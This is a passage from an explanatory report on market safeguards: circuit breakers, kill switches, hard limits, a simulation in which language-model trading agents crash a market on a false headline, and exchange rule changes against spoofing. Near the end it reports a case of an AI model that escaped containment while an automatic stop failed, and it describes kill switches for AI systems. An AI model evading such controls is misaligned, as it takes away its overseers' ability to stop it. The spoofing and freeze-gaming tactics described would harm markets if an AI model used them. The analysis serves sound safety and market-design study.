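In 2010 the same exchange's five-second pause came just before a recovery. It stopped the market that others followed for the price of American shares. The 2016 pause removed a reference price in the middle of the night in London, when few people were available to replace it. The committee did not blame any single cause, and the pound might have fallen as far without the pause.

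### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide breaker stopped trading four times as the pandemic spread. In each case, the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | At the opening | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the bad news was real and a breaker cannot make shares worth more. A rush to sell like the one in China would have taken the index to the next limit, a 13% fall, within minutes, but it never fell that far. One reason may be that the American limits were much further apart than the Chinese ones.

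In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the 7%, 13% and 20% limits. Its members had designed or operated the system they were judging, and with only four halts there was no good comparison group. The episode is stronger evidence that markets can tolerate such halts in a real crisis than that the halts improve prices.

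In Tokyo, on the morning of 13 March, the day of the Toyota example, trading paused at the opening for nearly all of the 500 companies in Kasahara and Yamada's data. Their results suggest that pauses help less on days like that.

### Choices for a designer

Anyone who adds a pause to any system of interacting agents has to decide what triggers it. A large price move is easy to measure, but by then the damage has begun. On 6 May 2010, the bids in the E-mini had fallen by more than half before the sell program started, so a trigger based on depth could have given an earlier warning. But spoofers can fake depth, so they could hide a shortage of buyers or create the appearance of one. Any single measure will also miss some failures, and language-model agents have crashed a simulated market without triggering its pause.

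If the system has several limits, they need to be far enough apart that reaching one does not make the next seem inevitable. Keeping the limits secret would reduce the rush to act before they are reached, but traders would also lose the reassurance that Hautsch and Horvath think encourages them to leave their orders open. An agent that learns by trial and error could probably work out a secret limit anyway if it reached the limit often enough.

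The right length for a pause depends on who has to act before trading restarts. Five seconds was enough for programs to enter new bids in 2010, but not for a person to find out whether the news was true. The market makers who stopped trading in shares that day had to check whether their data were wrong, how much they had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel their trades. If trading reopens as soon as orders balance, as in Tokyo, nobody has to guess the length in advance, but this works only if somebody is willing to take the other side.

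How a market reopens matters as much as how long it pauses. An auction sets one price for all the waiting orders, which prevents the first few trades from starting a new cascade. But nobody can accept an order during a pause, so displaying a false one carries no risk until trading resumes. During the Nasdaq pauses, traders placed orders and then cancelled between 30 and 50% of them before trading resumed. Most of these cancellations were probably honest changes of mind. An exchange could discourage false orders by banning cancellations in the last few seconds of a pause, but honest traders would then be unable to cancel in response to late news.

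A designer also has to decide how much of the system to pause at once. If one exchange stops and others continue, trading moves to the exchange with the weakest protection, as seems to have happened with Accenture. If a pause removes a price that others rely on, they may have to stop too. Before pausing any part of a system, its operator should list who uses that part's output and what they will do without it. The list should include agents that pause themselves, because a hundred agents with the same threshold can all withdraw in the same second.

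None of these choices makes a circuit breaker a defence against manipulation. A spoof as small as the $4 one would never trigger it, and Sarao withdrew his orders five minutes before CME's pause. A pause stops all traders, honest or not, for the same length of time and then lets them back in. It can give investigators time to look, but in a market they would need the account records described earlier to find the manipulator, and some other power to remove the manipulator.

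## Stopping a single agent: kill switches and hard limits

A kill switch gives an owner, a broker or an exchange that power. It cancels one trader's or agent's open orders and blocks new ones at once, while everyone else keeps trading. Stopping an agent this way takes five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Decide to stop the agent, which takes someone with the authority to do it.
3. Cancel its open orders on every exchange where it has any.
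4. Block new orders. This has to happen at the same time as the cancellation, or an agent that is still running will simply replace its orders.
5. Deal with the position, meaning whatever the agent has already bought or sold. Cancelling orders does not undo trades.

A hard limit works without anyone having to notice a problem or decide what to do. For example, a computer can check each order before sending it and reject any that would take an agent's holdings above 10,000 shares. But someone has to choose that number in advance, and the limit stops only problems that involve exceeding it. A kill switch can stop an agent for any reason, including one nobody foresaw. A firm can also combine the two, so that breaching a limit triggers the kill switch.

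Two expensive accidents show how these steps fail. Neither involved manipulation or a learning agent, but regulators documented both almost minute by minute.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the function since.

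When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

From about 8 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the disabled function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. They had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the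 same fault on them.

The most important control Knight lacked was an automatic limit on its total position. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that pace, they would have passed $2 million almost immediately, and even an automatic limit a hundred times as high would have stopped the router within about a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build such a limit, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when their losses got too large.

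### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup had many more limits than Knight, but its limits had gaps. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the value. But according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a price feed was down and the system substituted −1 for the missing price, so the screen showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

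A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those with one click. A second window showed that $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual shares cancelled them | $248 billion |
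| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| They traded | $1.4 billion |

The damage was limited partly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

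The hard blocks checked each stock's order separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but a basket of 349 orders can total almost $700 billion without any order exceeding $2 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A spoofer can exploit a similar gap by splitting a large order into several small ones to get past a limit on single orders.

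London did have a soft block of $100 million on whole baskets, but the price feed was down, so the warning said only that the system could not find the basket's value. A limit that relies on outside data gives little protection if orders can still go through when the data are missing.

Another control suspended orders in a share once its price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders.

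Human monitoring did not make up for these gaps. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's largest banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had dealt with it.

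The orders began trading at 8:56. At 9:07 the trader saw an unexpected position on another screen, and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. A better kill switch could have stopped them about three minutes sooner, and quicker detection could have stopped them ten minutes sooner.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The PRA had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls. It criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, since tests that followed an order from one system to the next could have exposed the gaps.

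### What the rules require

The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, was already in force when Knight's router failed. It requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to have automatic limits that block orders once a customer, or the firm as a whole, exceeds a preset amount of credit or capital. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify them every year.

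Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. The staff had mostly listed existing limits and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, also requires checks on orders before they reach the market. Firms that trade by algorithm must also keep a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, as Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. The kill function cancels open orders but does not close any position the firm still holds afterward.

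These rules guard mainly against broken programs and typing errors. Coscia could afford his orders and placed them deliberately, so limits of this kind would not necessarily have stopped them. A broker or exchange can use a kill switch to stop suspected spoofing, but it has to detect the spoofing first, and detection produces false alarms.

A $4 billion block would clearly have stopped a $444 billion basket. It is harder to know how much kill switches reduce losses in general, because neither case isolates their effect. A field study would have to compare similar faults at firms with and without a switch, or before and after a rule required one. Enforcement orders cannot supply that comparison, because regulators have little to report when a firm stops a faulty program within two seconds.

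### Four hundred agents and a false headline

In a simulation, researchers can switch on one safeguard and leave everything else unchanged. Wang and Saxena measured how real language models respond to bad news, then tested safeguards this way in a simulated market of language-model agents.

The researchers tested three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the company, the recent price change and whether the position was already losing money. Half the cases included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 cases three times, making 324 decisions in total.

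DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall.

The researchers also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on a fake press release that had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, a technology company, in 2000. Luna almost always held when shown a 2013 message from a hacked Associated Press account that reported explosions at the White House, and it usually wrote that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the message named Barack Obama, and it identified the hoax in many of the other cases. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in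 96%. Tests that use famous hoaxes may therefore measure whether an agent remembers the hoax.

Next, the researchers put up to 800 agents in a simulated market for one stock and used the measured probabilities to determine when each agent bought or sold. Each share was always worth $100. Simple "value traders" bought when the price was below that and sold when it was above, trading 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Four minutes is roughly how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes to make a decision. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a price fall of 5% or more as a crash.

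The headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 400 agents, every run crashed whichever model the agents followed, and the price fell by about 9.6% on average.

The speed of the selling explains most of this. Sales push the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as others are selling, so a steady sale lowers the price by roughly

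fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

- A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%.
- The headline reaches 14 in 15 of the agents, so 400 DeepSeek agents sell about 112,000 shares. They do it within four minutes, or at 467 a second, which gives a fall of about $5.80.

The agents sold fewer shares than the program but caused a much larger fall. The rest of the 9.6% probably comes from the agents selling in blocks of 300 and from the model's assumption that each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile.

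Other tests of the agents used no false news. In one, the shock came from the ten-minute selling program. In another, a larger selling program caused a 9.2% fall by itself, about as large as the Flash Crash. DeepSeek agents made both falls worse because they sold once they were losing money.

### What each safeguard did

Wang and Saxena compared three safeguards that work without input from the language model. A freeze blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within a minute. Hard limits cap each agent's holdings at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

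| Safeguard | False headline | Selling program | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked against every shock. The hard limits acted more slowly after the headline because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. Of the headline runs with hard limits, 6% still crashed. The source check did nothing when the agents were reacting to prices, and when it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of headline runs crashed.

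Limit Up-Limit Down, the US mechanism that pauses trading in a single stock, did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, even though the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The mechanism bases its price band on a five-minute average, and because the agents sold over four minutes, that average fell along with the price.

This does not prove that a safeguard attached to the agents is better than one run by the exchange, because the two had very different triggers. The freeze began after a fall of about 15 to 25 cents on a $100 share, by a rough calculation from the model's settings. An exchange that paused trading after so small a fall might also have prevented the crashes, though it would have stopped everyone else from trading too.

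A trigger this sensitive causes false halts. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's could take up 24 minutes of the hour. Gemini's agents triggered more halts because they bought after small falls, and one order for 300 shares moves the price by at least 12 cents. A less sensitive trigger reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, it still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

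A manipulator could also trigger the freeze by selling just enough to cross the threshold, then trade while the agents were unable to respond. The owner could make the threshold less predictable or require a second sign of trouble, but either change would delay some necessary halts.

### Halting an agent or selling what it holds

The hard limits in the table stop an agent without selling its shares. Many investors instead use a stop order, also called a stop-loss, which sells the position. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

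Each wave of sales triggered the next, as in the chain of stop orders that CME's pause interrupted in 2010. Stop-loss sales bypassed the freeze, so it did not help, and the larger crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. An owner who combines safeguards has to check that none can trade while another is meant to stop trading.

A stop-loss is reasonable for a single agent. Selling 300 shares hardly moves the price, and it protects the owner if the fall continues. The rule becomes dangerous when hundreds of agents follow it, and an owner usually cannot tell how many others do.

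Halting an agent is also risky, because its owner still holds the shares and the bad news may be true. The researchers tested this by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled close to the new value.

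That result favours halting, but the simulated value traders always bring the price back to what the share is worth, so an agent loses no money by waiting once the news is out. A real owner may be unable to wait because it has borrowed the money or holds more than it can afford. Knight had serious capital problems after its accident, and it still held $6.65 billion of positions after stopping the router. A halt gives the owner time to decide how to reduce a position, preferably in small pieces. Even when every simulated agent split its sale into four orders, though, the headline always crashed the market with 400 or more agents, although it no longer did with 200.

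### How far to trust the simulation

One of the more important assumptions is that all 400 agents run on a four-minute cycle, though they make their decisions at different moments within it. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle, between one and ten minutes long, only 13% of headline runs crashed. This setting is probably more realistic, because real agents do not share a timetable. Varying the cycles raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

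DeepSeek agents deepened the larger crash to 35.9% when they traded faster, making decisions every minute. Mixing the three models hardly helped after the headline, because all three sold in response to it.

The simulated market is about as deep as that of a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, so their positions would total $45 million, or about 18% of all the money in agent accounts at Robinhood. Those accounts held less than $2,000 on average in October. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but that comparison makes the risk look more immediate than it is because it ignores the size of the accounts.

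The agents were also much simpler than real ones. They held a single share and had one prompt, and in most runs the computer drew their decisions from the earlier answers instead of asking a model again. To check this last shortcut, the researchers had Luna make each decision live for the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as before.

The simulation provides little evidence about kill switches that a person operates, because every safeguard in it was automatic. In the run described in detail, the price did not move until the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. A person who took as long as Citigroup's trader to notice would have stopped the agents only after they had sold.

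### Stopping AI agents in practice

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. This gap is less serious because none of the released code can place real orders, and whoever connects it to a broker can add limits. But one paper described a stop-loss that was missing from its code, so a buyer should test a safeguard before relying on it.

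Regulators are considering stops that would cover many firms' agents at once. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulations to explore and did not propose a rule. She also said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

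A market-wide kill switch for AI agents alone would need a reliable way to tell their orders from everyone else's. Without one, it would have to stop all trading, as an ordinary circuit breaker does. The switch would also remove any agents that were buying, and in the simulation Gemini's agents sometimes bought when the price fell.

AI developers need kill switches for their own systems too. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that can stop the models used in its research, halting a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (*Control Room*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026), the delay occurs because each time a job tries to run a model, the software checks the job's permission against a temporary copy that can be slightly out of date.

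Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with the two trading accidents, although Knight's router would have built up about $86 million of unwanted positions in that time. The figure is also measured from the decision, so it leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September someone at OpenAI acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

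If the new system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again. This avoids what happened at Citigroup, where a limit stopped working when its data disappeared. A trading agent would need an exception that lets a separate program cancel its open orders without going through the model. Stopping the model's output does not withdraw orders it has already placed, and a market maker is easy to exploit if its offers stay open while it is frozen.

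## Changing market rules so that manipulation stops paying

A kill switch stops an agent after someone has noticed a problem. An exchange can also change its rules so that false orders earn less, whoever sends them, without having to catch anyone or prove intent. Unlike a fine, such a change also affects learning algorithms directly, because an agent that learns from its trading profit will learn that spoofing is no longer profitable.

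### Why spoofing survives when everyone knows about it

Traders could protect themselves by ignoring all cancelled orders. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why they don't, even when they all know that some traders spoof.

Here is their model with invented numbers. A share is worth either $9 or $11, with equal probability. Half the traders know which, and the others buy or sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker that doesn't know the value sets prices at which it breaks even on average, so it charges $10.50 to someone who simply buys.

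A spoofer who wants to buy first places a sell order and cancels it. The market maker can't tell whether this was a spoof. If one honest trader cancelled a sale and another is now buying, their orders offset each other, and the share is worth $10 on average. If a spoofer placed both orders, only the purchase is real, and the right price is $10.50. The market maker therefore charges something in between:

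price = $10 + $0.50 × s / (s + h)

where s is the fraction of traders who spoof, and h reflects how often two honest traders would produce the same pattern. If 20% of traders are in a position to spoof and honest traders cancel 40% of their orders, h is 0.12.

| Traders who spoof | Price after a cancelled sell order | Spoofer's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| 3% | $10.10 | $0.40 |
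| 8% | $10.20 | $0.30 |
| 18% | $10.30 | $0.20 |

As more traders spoof, the market maker becomes more suspicious and each spoof saves less. If the expected penalty is 30 cents per spoof, spoofing spreads until 8% of traders do it. A penalty of 40 cents reduces that to 3%.

How often honest traders cancel orders matters as much as penalties. If they never cancelled, a cancelled order would not fool anyone. With the penalty at 30 cents, halving honest cancellations would halve the share of traders who spoof, from 8% to 4%.

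The model also predicts that spoofing is most common when a moderately large share of traders are informed. With the same penalty and cancellations, about 4% of traders spoof when 40% are informed, 11% when 70% are, and 6% when 90% are. Spoofing is less common when few traders are informed because the market maker then hardly reacts to orders. It also becomes less common when nearly all traders are informed, because a sale followed by a purchase then reveals the spoofer.

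*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a market in which traders choose whether to learn from the order book or ignore it. Fewer traders chose to learn from it when a spoofer was present, but some still did because it remained useful despite the false orders.

Williams and Skrzypacz's model is highly simplified. Its spoofer cancels before making the real trade, whereas most spoofers cancel afterwards, and it has no order book with several prices. They also did not test any of the rule changes below. But the model suggests that an exchange can discourage spoofing by making cancellable orders less informative or riskier to display, or by giving honest traders fewer reasons to cancel.

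Exchanges have also changed their rules to slow the race to snipe out-of-date quotes. Evidence about that race doesn't show how the changes affect spoofing.

| Rule change | Tested against manipulation? | Tested against the speed race? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying different parts of the order book | Yes, in Korea and in simulations | No |
| Matching orders in batches | No | Indirectly, in Taiwan |
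| Delaying incoming orders | No | Yes, in Canada |
| Blocking self-matches | In simulation, but only against self-matches | No |

### Changing what traders can see

Until the end of 2001, the Korea Exchange displayed the quantities at the five best prices on each side of the order book. It also published the total quantity of all orders on each side, however far they were from the current price.

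A sample order book in Korea Exchange's *Publication of Quotation Information* helps show why that total was easy to fake. Buyers bid for 20,000 shares at ten prices from 10,550 won down to 10,100, and sellers offer 12,040. If these were the only orders and a spoofer added a bid for 30,000 shares at 9,500 won, the price would have to fall about 10% before that bid could trade. But under the old rule, the bid would have immediately raised the published buying total to 50,000, and the imbalance between the buying and selling totals from 0.25 to 0.61.

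Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, examined the exchange's complete order and trade records, which identified individual accounts. They found investors placing orders that were unlikely to trade but made the published totals look lopsided. About half of these orders accompanied day trading. The investors tended to target small companies with low-priced, volatile shares and less transparent management.

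Lee and colleagues report "substantial extra profits" for the spoofers. An earlier study, *Manipulative Orders in Korea Stock Exchange* (박, 이 and 장, 2004), puts spoofers' extra return over ordinary trading at about 2.5% of the money invested. About 1% of all orders met that study's definition of spoofing, and most of those were false bids.

On 2 January 2002 the exchange stopped publishing the totals for the whole book and began displaying ten prices on each side instead of five. In the example, the bid at 9,500 won would no longer have been visible. Lee and colleagues found that spoofing orders became far less frequent after the change.

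The rule change probably caused much of that fall, because it removed the number that spoofers had been distorting. 박 and colleagues also found that the remaining spoofing had less influence on the affected shares. But the two studies share authors and examine the same event, so neither independently confirms the other.

The before-and-after comparison has other weaknesses. The new rule covered the whole exchange, so there were no unaffected Korean shares to compare with. The exchange also started hiding the totals and showing more prices on the same day, so nobody can tell which change had the larger effect. And some spoofers may have moved their false orders closer to the best price, where a search for orders with little chance of trading could miss them.

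They would have had good reason to try, because a new bid at 10,100 won in the sample book would be visible under the new rule and still have 20,000 shares ahead of it. 박 and colleagues found that spoofers kept earning extra returns after the change. The new display seems to have ended the easiest form of spoofing without making all spoofing unprofitable.

The change does not seem to have hurt honest traders much. In *The More Transparent, the Better?*, Khil, Park and Shin studied four changes that made the exchange's order book more transparent. Liquidity generally improved, though not by a statistically significant amount, and investors cancelled fewer orders. But the sample covered the largest and most actively traded shares, while the spoofers had preferred small companies.

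After the display change, Korea also adopted a law that, from July 2015, let it fine anyone who placed large numbers of orders that were unlikely to trade and might unfairly affect prices, even without proof of specific intent, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Laws to Curb Market Disruptive Activities to Take Effect* (2015).

### Hiding the best prices

The Korean change showed traders more prices, whereas Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, propose hiding some. Their mechanism hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the order book, but orders at those levels can still trade. In the order book from the first section, hiding one level would conceal the bids at $10.00 and the offers at $10.02, so the best visible prices would be $9.99 and $10.03.

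A spoofer's bid at $10.00 would then be invisible, so it would mislead nobody. For other traders to see the bid, the spoofer would have to place it at a lower price, where it affects their expectations less.

The researchers simulated 64 ordinary traders and one potential spoofer. The spoofer bought units cheaply, displayed a false bid for 200 units and then sold at the higher price. Ordinary traders could choose from nine strategies that ignored the order book and four that learned from it. For each version of the market, the researchers looked for combinations of strategies in which nobody could gain by being the only one to switch.

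Hiding one or two levels of the order book reduced both the price distortion and the spoofer's profit, and in some settings the spoofer stopped spoofing. Ordinary traders were better off than with a fully visible book when the asset's value changed slowly or moderately. When it changed quickly, hiding even one level made them worse off, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible.

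Hiding four levels could make the order book so uninformative that most traders stopped learning from it. In two of the three kinds of market, one stable outcome was for everyone to ignore the book, which usually left ordinary traders much worse off. The benefits of hiding fewer levels were modest. Apart from the outcomes in which everyone ignored the book, ordinary traders' combined gains differed by no more than about 3%, with or without spoofing or cloaking.

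A spoofer can also probe for the hidden prices by entering a one-unit bid slightly above the best visible one. If the probe reveals a hidden bid, the spoofer cancels the probe and places the large false order just behind the hidden bid. The researchers conclude that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains.

That conclusion is too strong. In all ten outcomes they tested, probing raised the spoofer's trading profit if it could make enough attempts, between one and 19 at a time depending on the step size. That profit accounts for the cost of probes that traded by accident, but not for the greater risk of detection from so many orders and cancellations, so the defence depends partly on somebody watching for them.

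A real exchange would also find it hard to hide its best prices, because many traders use them to judge whether they are getting a fair deal, as the victims in Mingran Wang's case probably did. An agent's owner could try something less drastic without waiting for the exchange to act. Wang, Hoang and colleagues propose traders that ignore orders at the price levels where false ones are most likely, or that correct their own prices for errors in what they learned from the order book.

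### Matching orders in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so being slightly faster than everyone else can be valuable. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes collecting orders and matching them in an auction, for example every tenth of a second. All trades in each auction happen at one price.

In the sniping example from the first section, the fastest trader made $24 by buying 300 shares from a market maker at $10.02 after good news had made them worth $10.10. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. A sniper that is ten microseconds faster gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, about one time in 10,000.

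Even if the market maker fails to withdraw its quote, the snipers have to compete on price. Suppose one bids $10.09 for 300 shares and another bids $10.10. Only 300 shares are available, so the auction price must be at least $10.09. The market maker then loses at most $3, so it can quote a narrower spread, which benefits honest traders.

The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured how much this race for speed costs. They used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could identify the losers of each race as well as the winner. For Britain's 100 largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute in each company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

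The average race was worth only about half a price step. But together the races cost other traders roughly 0.5 basis points of everything traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. These estimates don't show that batch auctions would reduce spoofing.

Whether frequent auctions would deter false orders depends largely on what the exchange displays. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, suggests holding auctions every second and hiding new orders until the interval ends, so that nobody could react to a false order while it was hidden. In the design that Budish and colleagues propose, the exchange publishes the unfilled orders after each auction, so a false order has to remain unfilled through at least one auction before it can mislead anyone. A false bid far below the market price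 would be unlikely to trade in that auction, but one close to the market price might.

Batching may make spoofing safer if traders can see orders while the exchange is collecting them, because nobody can accept a false bid before the auction. A trading pause has the same effect. The Korea Exchange displays an expected price and quantity before its auctions, along with the three best prices on each side. In September 2002, it stopped publishing order totals before auctions, nine months after it stopped publishing them during ordinary trading.

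### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan offers rare evidence on how batching affects trading costs. Its stock exchange had long matched orders in auctions, and between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to five. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this improved the market overall. On 23 March 2020, the exchange replaced auctions during the trading day with continuous matching.

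Effective spreads (what traders actually pay) rose sharply that day and stayed at the new level. Budish and colleagues' theory predicts this, because market makers charge more when faster traders can trade against their out-of-date quotes. But Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) studied the same switch and, according to The TRADE, found narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher trading volume under continuous trading.

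Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a direct interest in how exchanges match orders. The timing also makes both results hard to interpret. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that a sell-off at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had wiped $340 billion off the market in two weeks. Spreads would probably have narrowed as the panic faded, whichever system the exchange used. The pandemic is less likely to explain a sudden jump on the day of the switch, although such jumps were common in March 2020.

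Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest. Continuous trading might be better than five-second auctions even if tenth-of-a-second auctions would be better than both. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argue that batching would make markets deeper and so less prone to small flash crashes. The Taiwanese results don't settle whether it would, and they don't measure spoofing.

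### Delaying incoming orders

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds before it processes an order. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Some orders waiting there automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges, and IEX updates them without the delay. If a price rises elsewhere, IEX can raise these offers before a sniper can buy at the old price. The delay doesn't protect ordinary offers, because their owners have to send cancellations through the same speed bump.

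The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a different kind of speed bump in 2015. It delayed orders that could trade immediately by a random one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders that only added to the book. This gave market makers on Alpha time to react to trades on other exchanges.

Suppose a buyer wants 600 shares and sends half the order to Alpha and half to another exchange. The other exchange fills its half at once. A market maker on Alpha sees that trade, expects the price to rise, and cancels its offer before the delayed half arrives. The market maker avoids a loss, but the buyer has to find the other 300 shares elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

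Aggarwal and colleagues summarise two studies of the change. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that it worsened trading conditions on Alpha and on exchanges without a speed bump. Anderson and colleagues (2021) found that liquidity improved mildly, although Alpha lost a significant share of trading to its rivals. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delay.

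As Aggarwal and colleagues describe them, neither study was about spoofing, which a speed bump like Alpha's could even encourage. A spoofer whose false bids are exempt from the delay has extra time to withdraw them when selling begins on another exchange. Honest market makers would also use that time to cancel more often. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, frequent honest cancellations make a spoofer's cancelled orders less suspicious and spoofing more profitable. Delaying new orders and cancellations equally would not give spoofers this advantage, but it would also protect honest market makers less.

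### Blocking trades with oneself

Self-match prevention solves a much narrower problem. Before matching two orders, the exchange checks whether they carry the same owner's identifier. If they do, it refuses the trade and must then decide what to do with the orders.

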